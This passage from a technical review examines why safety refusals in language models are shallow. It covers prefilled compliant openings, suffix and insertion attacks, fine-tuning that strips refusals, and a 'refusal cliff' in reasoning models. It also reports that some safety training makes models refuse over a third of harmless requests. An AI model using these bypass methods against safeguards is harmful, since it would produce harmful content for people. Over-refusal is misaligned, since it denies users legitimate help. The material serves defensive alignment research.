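Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 where the two models make identical predictions. In both pairs it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later.

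On the same 330 requests, the Llama instruct model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma instruct model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. In another test, Qi and colleagues gave the base models openings like these and let them write the rest.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
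| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the instruct models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. A five-word opening therefore removed nearly all of the difference in harmful answers between a model with safety training and one without.

The test shows that base models can finish a refusal that something else has started, but not that they detected the harm. In ordinary text, writers who say "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do the thing they declined, so a base model would probably keep declining after those words even if the request were for a soup recipe. Base models lack a reliable way to choose that opening for harmful requests and not for others, and the link provides one.

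### What the training examples leave out

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to gaps in the training data. In supervised tuning, the example responses to harmful requests refuse from the first word. Nobody naturally writes an answer that gives three steps of a burglary and then apologises, so the data has no examples of a response that starts to comply and then refuses. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it can correct only mistakes that the model still makes.

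Suppose a model opens 99.9% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. If developers sample 10,000 answers, the model can learn what to do after a compliant opening from only 10 of them. If it completes the harmful answer in nine of those ten, its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.09%. Training it to turn back in half of the nine cases would lower that rate to 0.045%, which would barely change the average reward, but it would cut the risk of a harmful answer after a compliant opening from 90% to 45%.

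Even the ten useful samples may not teach the model to recover from a compliant opening. The reward applies to the whole answer, so the model can instead get a higher reward by making such openings even rarer.

Direct Preference Optimization avoids the sampling problem, because developers can supply a complete harmful answer to train against. But its loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, which is a product:

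$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the harmful answer $h$, and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never starts the harmful answer but would certainly finish it if given the first token.

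### Training on interrupted answers

If models refuse mainly in their first words because training lacks examples of later refusals, adding such examples should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 "safety recovery" examples, which teach the model to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Half the time they left out the harmful opening, as in ordinary refusal training. They also included harmless requests, paired with the model's answers from before fine-tuning, to preserve its normal behaviour.

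| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised-suffix attack, two benchmarks | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, two benchmarks | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. In a comparison of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Suffix attacks still worked nearly a fifth of the time, even after the model had learned to recover.

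For answers that start harmfully, these gains probably depend more on where the refusal comes in the training examples than on extra refusal training in general. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on safety data from Qi and colleagues, once with ordinary refusals and once with refusals that followed a harmful opening. In tests with harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens, the first version still gave harmful answers 75–84% of the time, and the second 4–21%.

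Qi and colleagues' other remedy protects the first tokens when someone fine-tunes an aligned model for a new purpose. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of each target token. Their version multiplies the usual training signal at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, $\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe, and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly the method protects that position. The weight is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the new model comes to favour the target token more than the aligned model did. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.1% to 2%. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is about 0.005, so learning at that position almost stops. With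 $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value from the sixth token on, it is still about 0.85.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9% with the ordinary method, but only to 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma, the final rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage even without the constraint. Training Llama to summarise conversations raised its rate to 23.4%, or 3.2% with the constraint, which barely affected the quality of the summaries. On mathematics problems, however, Llama's accuracy after training was 37.4% with the constraint, compared with 41.7% without it.

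Protecting the first five tokens could preserve refusals only if those tokens strongly affect whether the model refuses. The method does not make alignment deeper, because it keeps the original model's openings and does not make the model better able to recover from a bad one.

### An explanation from confident continuation

The gaps in the data explain why models don't learn to recover, but not why training on complete refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, mainly changes the first few tokens. Lyu and colleagues offer a formal explanation based on autoregressive consistency, their term for a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has started.

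Their main assumption is that the base model becomes nearly certain of the next token once a response is under way. For every request $x$ and response $y$ in the alignment data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The argument then has three steps.

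1. When a model is nearly certain of a token, small changes to its logits barely change its probabilities. If the parameters can affect the logits only to a limited degree $C$, the probabilities at late positions respond to the parameters with a strength below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
2. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the parameters. This holds for supervised tuning and for Direct Preference Optimization.
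3. After one small update, the model is still nearly certain at late positions, so the next update leaves them almost alone too, and so on through training.

The theorem makes the third step precise. Training takes $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, no gradient is larger than $G$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that reflects how smoothly the model responds to its parameters. If

$$\eta \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta} - \sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha K G}$$

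then the trained model's predictions at every late position stay within a distance $\delta$ of the base model's.

The condition limits how far training can move the parameters, since that distance is at most $\eta K G$. Any model changes little if it trains little enough, so the theorem is informative only to the extent that a more confident base model can be trained further before its late predictions change. For $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted distance is $0.1/\alpha$ when the base model is almost certain, but about $0.007/\alpha$ when $\epsilon$ is 0.5.

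The second figure is closer to reality. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They note that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and they claim support only for a softer version of the assumption. In supervised tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. At an average probability of 0.5, a late token still produces half the gradient of a completely unexpected one, and a long refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. Confident continuation probably contributes to shallow alignment, but the measured effect is too weak to explain all of it.

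Lyu and colleagues call alignment shallow when the aligned model fits the training data at early positions and stays close to the base model at late ones. Their theorem also assumes the first part and proves only the second. The proof covers plain gradient descent on supervised tuning or Direct Preference Optimization, but not reinforcement learning on sampled answers, for which the example of the 10,000 answers is the better explanation.

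Their account makes a new prediction. If models tend to continue what they have started, harmful text inserted anywhere in an answer should be able to redirect it, even after a long refusal. Lyu and colleagues tested this with insertion attacks, which disturb an answer partway through. These succeeded over 75% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. Training on bad openings helped only partly, leaving success rates of 18–34% against the Llama model, while training on disturbances throughout the answer lowered them to 3–6%. For Gemma, attacks at the start of the answer succeeded slightly more often after the broader training than after training on bad openings alone.

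The result shows that extending refusals deeper from the start of a response does not fully protect the middle. Consistency explains this result less well, because a model partway through a refusal should also tend to keep refusing. The theory does not explain why a few harmful words should outweigh the many tokens of refusal before them.

### An explanation from position

Bach and colleagues had proposed a different cause in November 2025, arguing that the model learns less at late tokens because of their position. Late tokens depend on a longer context, which they believe dilutes the training signal as it passes through attention. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the computation at early positions receives a training signal from many tokens, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction.

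The second reason is plausible, but the first is doubtful for a transformer. During training, the model processes all positions in parallel, and the signal from each token passes back through the same number of layers regardless of the token's position.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a late token to which the model assigns low probability. According to Lyu and colleagues, such a token should produce a strong training signal, because the signal weakens only when the model is confident. According to Bach and colleagues, the signal should be weak at any late position. Safety recovery examples are a natural test, since a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer is both late and improbable. Training on only 256 of them drastically changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's behaviour, which favours Lyu and colleagues' explanation. This evidence is not decisive, because a weak signal can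 still have a large effect after enough training, and the examples were not designed to compare the two explanations.

Bach and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from the predictions of finished models. They counted "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. The count fell from about 45 at the first positions to 35 later for harmful requests with a compliant opening, and from 30 to 25 for ordinary requests. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so part of what looks like shallow safety training may be a general change in how models begin their answers.

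The count is hard to interpret as a sign of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model. Bach and colleagues attribute high early counts to a conflict between the two models' preferences, but later counts to incomplete training. The two models also came from different releases, Llama 3.1 for the base model and Llama 3 for the instruct model.

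An experiment by Bach and colleagues gives stronger evidence that these tokens matter. They penalized tokens favored by the base model while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answers. The success rate of attacks that fixed the first four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most ability tests. But the penalty increased the model's divergence from its base model throughout the response, from about 1.8 to 10 at the start and from 0.5 to 6 later, so the experiment does not show that the later positions were the ones that needed repair.

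### How much of refusal fits in the last step

If alignment mostly changes how answers begin, a very simple change to a base model might reproduce it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tested this by leaving all the layers of a base model untouched and training only the matrix that converts the final hidden state into token scores. The altered model learned to imitate the instruct model's predictions:

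$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\, h$$

Here $W_b$ is the base model's original matrix, $h$ is the model's final hidden state, and $\Delta W$ is the learned change. Any knowledge $\Delta W$ can capture counts as superficial, because $\Delta W$ only re-weights words and cannot change how the model combines information from the text.

The Llama 2 base and chat models differed mostly in the first ten or so tokens, where the new matrix reduced the divergence almost to zero. Later differences were harder to reproduce. With the new matrix, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 66% to 0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 0% in the 13-billion-parameter model, matching the chat models. The matrix recovered only about 58% of the improvement in mathematics.

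This result is evidence about recognition as well as depth. The altered model refused harmful requests but still answered mathematics problems, so the base model's final hidden state must have contained enough information for a linear readout to tell the two apart. This distinction is coarse, however, and vocabulary alone could be enough to make it. The result also shows that a model can turn recognition into refusal without any change to its MLPs, although MLPs write most of the refusal signal in ordinary instruct models.

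"Superficial" describes the kind of change, which can still involve many parameters. For the smaller Llama model, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $\Delta W$ contains about 131 million adjustable numbers. The score of 0% on AdvBench also does not show that such refusals would survive a jailbreak, because AdvBench contains plain harmful requests.

### Refusal before the first word

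Safety training may tie refusal to the template tokens, which come before the first word of the response. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that safety-aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered at these tokens, a fault they call template-anchored safety alignment. They found it in a range of aligned models, whose attention tended to shift from the request to the template when the request was harmful. Jailbreaks could exploit this reliance, and separating safety from the template showed promise as a defence.

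The idea fits the drop in refusals that Zhao and colleagues saw without the template tokens, and Li and Harris's evidence that models prevent harmful answers mostly through processing before the answer begins. But most refusals survived without the template, so it can't be the only place where refusal arises. Removing the tokens also put the model in an unfamiliar situation, which may explain part of the drop.

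Template anchoring and shallow alignment probably have a common origin. A model predicts the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the last template token. If training changes the first token most, it must change the computation leading up to the last template token. That position is also the same in every conversation, which makes it a convenient place to attach a refusal.

### Does early mean weak?

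If a model refuses harmful requests well, its predictions for the first token of a response to one should differ sharply from the base model's. After "I cannot", the two models may predict similar tokens, because the base model can also complete a refusal. So even a perfectly robust model would have high divergence from the base model early in an ordinary refusal and low divergence later.

Qi and colleagues' measurement is better than this because it follows harmful answers. If a model kept favoring refusal throughout such an answer, its predictions should keep differing from the base model's, though the difference at each token may be small.

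| | Aligned model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening with a refusal | 99.9% | 20% | 1.60 |
| Chance, at each later token, of breaking off to refuse | 5% | 0.01% | 0.26 |

A falling divergence curve doesn't show whether a model is good at breaking off harmful answers it has started or never does so. For simplicity, the calculation treats each token as a choice between refusing and not refusing. The divergence falls by more than four-fifths after the opening, a pattern that resembles shallow alignment, but a 5% chance of breaking off at each token means that the model would stop about 92% of harmful answers within 50 tokens. Its later divergence is also lower than the 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B.

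Once Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer contained a few harmful tokens, the model completed it about half the time, so its refusal is weak after the first words. Bach and colleagues used their own harmful openings, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86–96% of the time on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. All of these are small open models. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer the obfuscated request and then refused, which shows that a production model can sometimes recover by itself.

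In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also consider the evidence compatible with the shallow alignment hypothesis only in selected models and settings. They do not think it establishes that all aligned models share one shallow structure, or that the first tokens explain every jailbreak. They also define the hypothesis more broadly, as the claim that some post-training changes a model's visible behaviour more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. This could be true even of a model whose refusals do not depend on the first tokens.

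### How early concentration relates to the link

The chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request is roughly the chance that it opens with compliance multiplied by the chance that it then continues. In ordinary use, the chance of opening with compliance depends mainly on how strongly recognizing harm is linked to refusing, and the chance of continuing depends on the depth of alignment. The table uses invented values for both chances.

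| | Continues 90% of the time (shallow) | Continues 10% of the time (deep) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with compliance 1% of the time (strong link) | 0.9% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
| Opens with compliance 20% of the time (weak link) | 18% harmful | 2% harmful |

When a model's recognition of harm is strongly linked to refusal, ordinary tests rarely reveal shallow alignment because the model seldom begins to comply and so seldom needs to recover. If something other than the model supplies a compliant opening, the probability of such an opening becomes 100%, and the probability of a harmful response from the model with a strong link and shallow alignment rises from 0.9% to 90%. Such attacks can work without weakening recognition or its link to refusal at the start of the response, because the model doesn't generate the opening.

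The two faults are related, because recovery also depends on recognition. To stop partway through an answer, a model must recognize at that point that something is harmful, and this recognition must change the next token. Deep alignment therefore requires recognition to affect the output throughout the response, as well as at the template tokens. Lyu and colleagues similarly conclude that safety alignment should connect the recognition of harm to recovery throughout the answer.

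It is less clear what the model should recognise at that point. It could be responding to the original request or to the harmful text it has just written. Safety recovery examples reward either, because they always pair a harmful request with a harmful partial answer. A model that learned to respond only to its own harmful text would stop once its answer contained obviously dangerous material, but perhaps not after an innocuous opening such as "Sure, here is". Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by probing hidden states just after a compliant opening, before the answer contains anything harmful. If the hidden states still represented the request as harmful, the failure to stop would lie in the link between recognition and refusal. Otherwise, the opening would have weakened recognition itself.

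## How reasoning models can recognise harm and still comply

A chat model that answers immediately must either refuse from the first word or stop complying partway through, and small open models often fail to stop. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, closes it with a few fixed tokens, and then begins the answer. Its tendency to refuse can form, weaken or reverse before the answer begins.

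If $x$ is the request and $r$ is a piece of reasoning, the chance of a refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

Here $P(r \mid x)$ is the chance that the model writes reasoning $r$ given request $x$, and $P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$ is the chance that it then refuses. This second probability would be the same for all reasoning if the request alone determined the outcome, and always close to 0 or 1 if the reasoning determined it.

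### Fixing the reasoning

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied refusal in four open reasoning models. Three learned to reason by distillation, or imitating text written by a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and had explicit safety training. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five answers following each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

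If the reasoning affects the answer, scores should vary less among answers that share the same reasoning than among answers that share only the request. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over requests.

| Model | Same request | Same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
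| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect, because the standard deviation of five answers tends to be smaller than that of 25. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of full compliance, regardless of the reasoning, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.18 for 25 answers to about 0.09 for five.

Individual requests are better evidence. For some of them, whether the model complies depends on which reasoning it happens to write. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five pieces of reasoning for one request, then gave ten new answers after each. It complied all ten times after two of the pieces and refused all ten times after the other three. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 requests with this sort of pattern in both R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, far more than chance would produce.

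### The opening sentence

To find which point in the reasoning settles the outcome, the researchers took 32 of these requests for each of the two models. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning and let the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcomes quickly became consistent, often after one sentence. For a request about identity theft, two openings that described another person asking the question led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.07, while two that treated the question as the model's own led to 0.87 and 0.98. But a fifth opening, also in the first person, averaged only 0.18, so grammatical person does not fully explain the difference.

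All five openings named the same crime, so the words that reveal the harm were present whether the model refused or complied. This suggests that the framing affected what the model did with that information. However, the researchers did not probe hidden states after each opening, so the framing could also have weakened recognition.

The same five sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the four clear cases scored 0.13, 0.15, 1.00 and 1.00. Both models were trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the same associations between openings and outcomes. The researchers tested the transfer in only one direction and did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

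In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn what deliberation looks like without learning to deliberate. But GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the distilled models in size and safety training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The finding also covers only requests chosen because the reasoning changed their outcome. On those requests, the distilled Llama model has something like shallow alignment, but at the start of its reasoning instead of its answer.

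### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked an internal signal through the text of several open reasoning models, including the two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found what looks like a reversal at the other end of the reasoning.

For each model, Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish refusal from non-refusal, using the last layer's hidden state at the final closing token of the reasoning. The refusal examples were harmful AdvBench requests that the model had refused, and the non-refusal examples were harmless requests with ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, and it was over 95% accurate on held-out ones. They called its output the refusal score and computed it at every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning.

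In models that did badly on safety tests, the score for harmful requests rose gradually and then levelled off well above the score for ordinary requests, about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. The researchers called this drop the refusal cliff, and it was larger in deeper layers.

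Better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. The closing tokens alone therefore don't cause the drop.

When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. The longer reasoning apparently made the model more likely to comply, even though the score stayed high while the model wrote it.

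### The heads behind the drop

The closing tokens are almost identical in every response, so any difference between requests at that point must come from earlier text, through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that pushed the score down. If $o_{\ell,j}$ is what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream at the cliff, its contribution is

$$s_{\ell,j} = w \cdot o_{\ell,j} + b$$

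where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. A low value means that the head, taken alone, pushes towards compliance. Only a small fraction of heads had strongly negative contributions, and most of these were in deeper layers. The researchers called them refusal suppression heads.

They then set the output of the most suppressive heads to zero and rescaled the result to keep the model stable. Removing about 3% of heads, or about 31 heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, brought the attack success rate below 10%. The rate had been about 32% on JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers didn't generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text collapse.

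The researchers chose the heads using the same probe that measures the refusal score, so the rise in that score is weak evidence that these heads affect compliance. The change in the answers is much better evidence, but it does not show that suppressing refusal is the heads' normal function. Removing heads might make a model more likely to refuse any request, and the safety tests used only harmful ones. Comparing the results with those for randomly chosen heads, and counting how many harmless requests the model refuses, would help to settle this.

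Yin and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use. A head can serve several purposes, so removing it may damage other abilities, and the rest of the network can compensate for its loss. Their analysis also leaves out the MLPs, which write most of the refusal signal in the instruct models that Weng and colleagues studied.

### Separate measurements of harm and refusal

In October 2026, Weng and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately as six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters reasoned. They trained new harmfulness probes for each of six positions, from the start of the model's turn to the start of the visible answer, so they didn't have to apply a probe trained at one position to another. For refusal, they used the Refusal Writing Score, which measures how far each module shifts the next-token prediction towards typical refusal words.

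The probes could still detect harm at all six positions. Their AUC fell during the reasoning, perhaps because those hidden states also carry a lot of information about the task, but it recovered at the start of the answer.

By contrast, the MLPs wrote little refusal evidence a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The amount did not build up over these points, but it jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the highest of the three values during reasoning was 1.73, compared with 18.72 at the start of the answer. The jump also appeared with the other three word lists that the researchers tried.

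The model may already have settled on refusing while the values were low. The score depends on a few words typical of refusals or helpful answers, and these are rarely likely to come next in the middle of a sentence of reasoning. Even if the reasoning had made refusal certain, the score could stay near zero until the model had to begin its answer. The jump shows when the model puts the outcome into words, which may be long after the reasoning has settled it.

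The jump also does not require reasoning, since the Qwen models still reached a median of 13.94 at the start of the answer with reasoning switched off. Attention contributed −1.47 at that point.

The attention swap that made Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B refuse many harmless requests had little effect when the models reasoned first. Refusals rose only from 7 to 9 out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma. This is some evidence that the decision to refuse depends partly on the written reasoning. One explanation is that the finished reasoning already favoured a normal answer, and changing a few signals at one position could not outweigh it.

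### What the refusal probe reads

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end. The probe's training data can't establish this, because every example was either harmful and refused or harmless and answered.

A simplified model shows the problem. Let $H$ be 1 if the hidden state marks the request as harmful and $R$ be 1 if it carries a tendency to refuse, with both 0 otherwise. Suppose the probe computes

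$$\text{score} = \sigma\!\left(\alpha H + \beta R - \tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

In the training data, $H$ and $R$ are always equal, so for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to 8, the probe gives refused harmful requests a score of 98% and answered harmless ones 2%. But with the same sum, a harmful request that the model is about to answer scores 88% if $\alpha$ is 6 and 12% if $\alpha$ is 2.

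The probe seems to measure mainly refusal at the closing tokens, because its score falls there even though the request is as harmful as before. Weng and colleagues found that harm became easier to detect at the start of the answer, which makes it less likely that the model has lost the information about harm. But most of their six models refuse well, so the distilled models could differ.

The score's meaning is much less certain during the reasoning. The probe was not trained on hidden states from those positions, and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states can reflect mainly harmfulness at one token and mainly refusal at another. A plateau that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones would be expected whether the score measures harmfulness or refusal.

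The opening-sentence experiment suggests that the signal reflects harmfulness rather than refusal. If one sentence can determine that R1-Distill-Llama-8B will comply, a signal that predicts refusal should be low from then on, but Yin and colleagues found that the signal plateaued at a high level in the same model. This is not conclusive because the two teams used different requests and the cliff curves are averages across requests. The model gave harmful answers to only 32% of JailbreakBench requests, so the requests it went on to refuse could have kept the average high.

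Yamaguchi and colleagues, however, found signs that the reasoning also carries a signal related to refusal. They averaged hidden states over the reasoning tokens, separately for responses that consistently ended in refusal and those that consistently ended in compliance, and took the difference. All of the requests were harmful or borderline, so this comparison confuses harm with refusal less than one that uses ordinary requests. Removing this direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in models that don't reason. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5–30% of their original value. But the researchers removed the direction at every token, including those of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal acts during the reasoning.

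The cliff is good evidence of a gap between recognition and refusal, but weaker evidence that the model was going to refuse and then switched to complying. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would be a fairer test. If that probe also scored high during reasoning that ended in compliance, the evidence for a late switch would be much stronger.

### Training on the worst cases

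Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose training examples, a method they call Cliff-as-a-Judge. For each harmful request in a safety dataset, they compute

$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

where $I$ is the refusal score on the plateau and $I'$ is the score after any drop. A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 gets a misalignment score of 0.7. They rank the requests by this score and fine-tune the model only on the top of the list.

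The full dataset was the WildJailbreak training set, which has about 40,000 examples. The table compares selection methods for the two distilled models, with the result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B first and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B second. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | Examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
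| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| Full dataset | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% | 40.8%, 43.4% |
| Chosen by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
| Chosen by the cliff | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

The 1.7% in the paper's abstract refers to these 700 examples. The introduction instead gives 1.3%, which would be about 520 examples, and an attack success rate below 5%. No result in the table matches these figures, and only one of the four attack success rates for the 700 examples is below 5%.

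The method removed most of the harmful answers and preserved general ability slightly better than training on the full dataset did, but its attack success rates were 2 to 5 percentage points higher. The uncertainty about what the probe measures matters less here. If the plateau reflects harmfulness, the method selects requests that the model recognises as harmful but is about to answer, which are natural examples for strengthening the link between recognition and refusal.

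It is less clear whether the size of the drop is the right criterion. None of the other methods used 700 examples, and a random selection of that size might have done nearly as well, since Qi and colleagues needed only 256 safety examples. A small dataset can also preserve ability because the model trains for fewer steps. The results don't include harmless requests that look harmful, so we can't tell whether the repaired models refuse too much.

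### Harmful aims that a model must infer

In all of these experiments, the request states the harm openly. Reasoning models also work through long documents, where a harmful aim may become clear only after the model has combined several pieces of information. In such cases, the model must work out the aim, recognise it as harmful and refuse.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 AdvBench requests. The context contained either the whole harmful request (the direct version) or only fragments that together implied the same aim (the inferred versions). A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted every answer below 5 as safe, so their safety ratio includes vague, incomplete and mistaken answers as well as refusals.

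With no other text in the context, the models gave safe answers to 100% of the direct requests but only 55% of the inferred ones. With 64,000 tokens of context, the rates fell to 95% and 42%. The models varied widely in the longest contexts, where GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 75–82% of the inferred requests and Gemini 3 Pro to 11–17%, depending on how the fragments were related.

Difficulty combining the fragments doesn't explain the gap. GPT-OSS-20B correctly worked out 95–100% of harmless aims presented in the same way. If it had failed to work out the harmful aims, it would also have struggled to give a fully harmful answer, so its safety ratio should have risen.

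Models could still be complying because they fail to recognise harm. Fu and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning at different levels of reasoning effort, with 16,000 tokens of context.

| Reasoning effort | Safe answers | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, more than three-quarters of the unsafe answers followed reasoning that never identified the harm. Most of these failures therefore seem to occur before the link between recognition and refusal, which is a problem for the claim that refusals fail at that link. There were far fewer unsafe answers at medium and high effort, but about 44% of them came with a warning, so failures to act on recognised harm made up a larger share. The labels depend on what the model wrote, and a probe might have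 detected recognition that the text did not express.

More reasoning thus helped when the model had to discover the harm. In GPT-OSS-120B, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised safe answers from 12% to 63% in the longest contexts. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding that cutting the reasoning short increased refusals, because they used distilled models and requests in which the harm was explicit. Those models had less to discover, and longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to abandon a refusal.

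Fu and colleagues also tested two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with methods designed to make reasoning models safer, called SafePATH and STAR-1.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, inferred | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Neither the SafePATH nor the STAR-1 version of the model gave a fully harmful answer to any direct request. When the harmful aim had to be inferred, SafePATH still gave fully harmful answers to about 18% of requests and STAR-1 to 45%. Both versions also refused more than a third of harmless requests that sound harmful. Compared with the original model, STAR-1 answered safely about 21 percentage points more often when the aim had to be inferred, but it also refused harmless requests about 35 points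 more often. Much of the improvement may therefore come from refusing more readily in general, and a smaller part from recognising harm that the model has to infer.

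## How refusals fail under attack, retraining and changed conditions

When a model helps with a harmful request, it has either failed to recognise the harm or recognised it without refusing. A probe that gives only a yes or no can confuse the two, because recognition can weaken without disappearing. As a simplified picture, suppose that a model refuses when

$$gH > \theta$$

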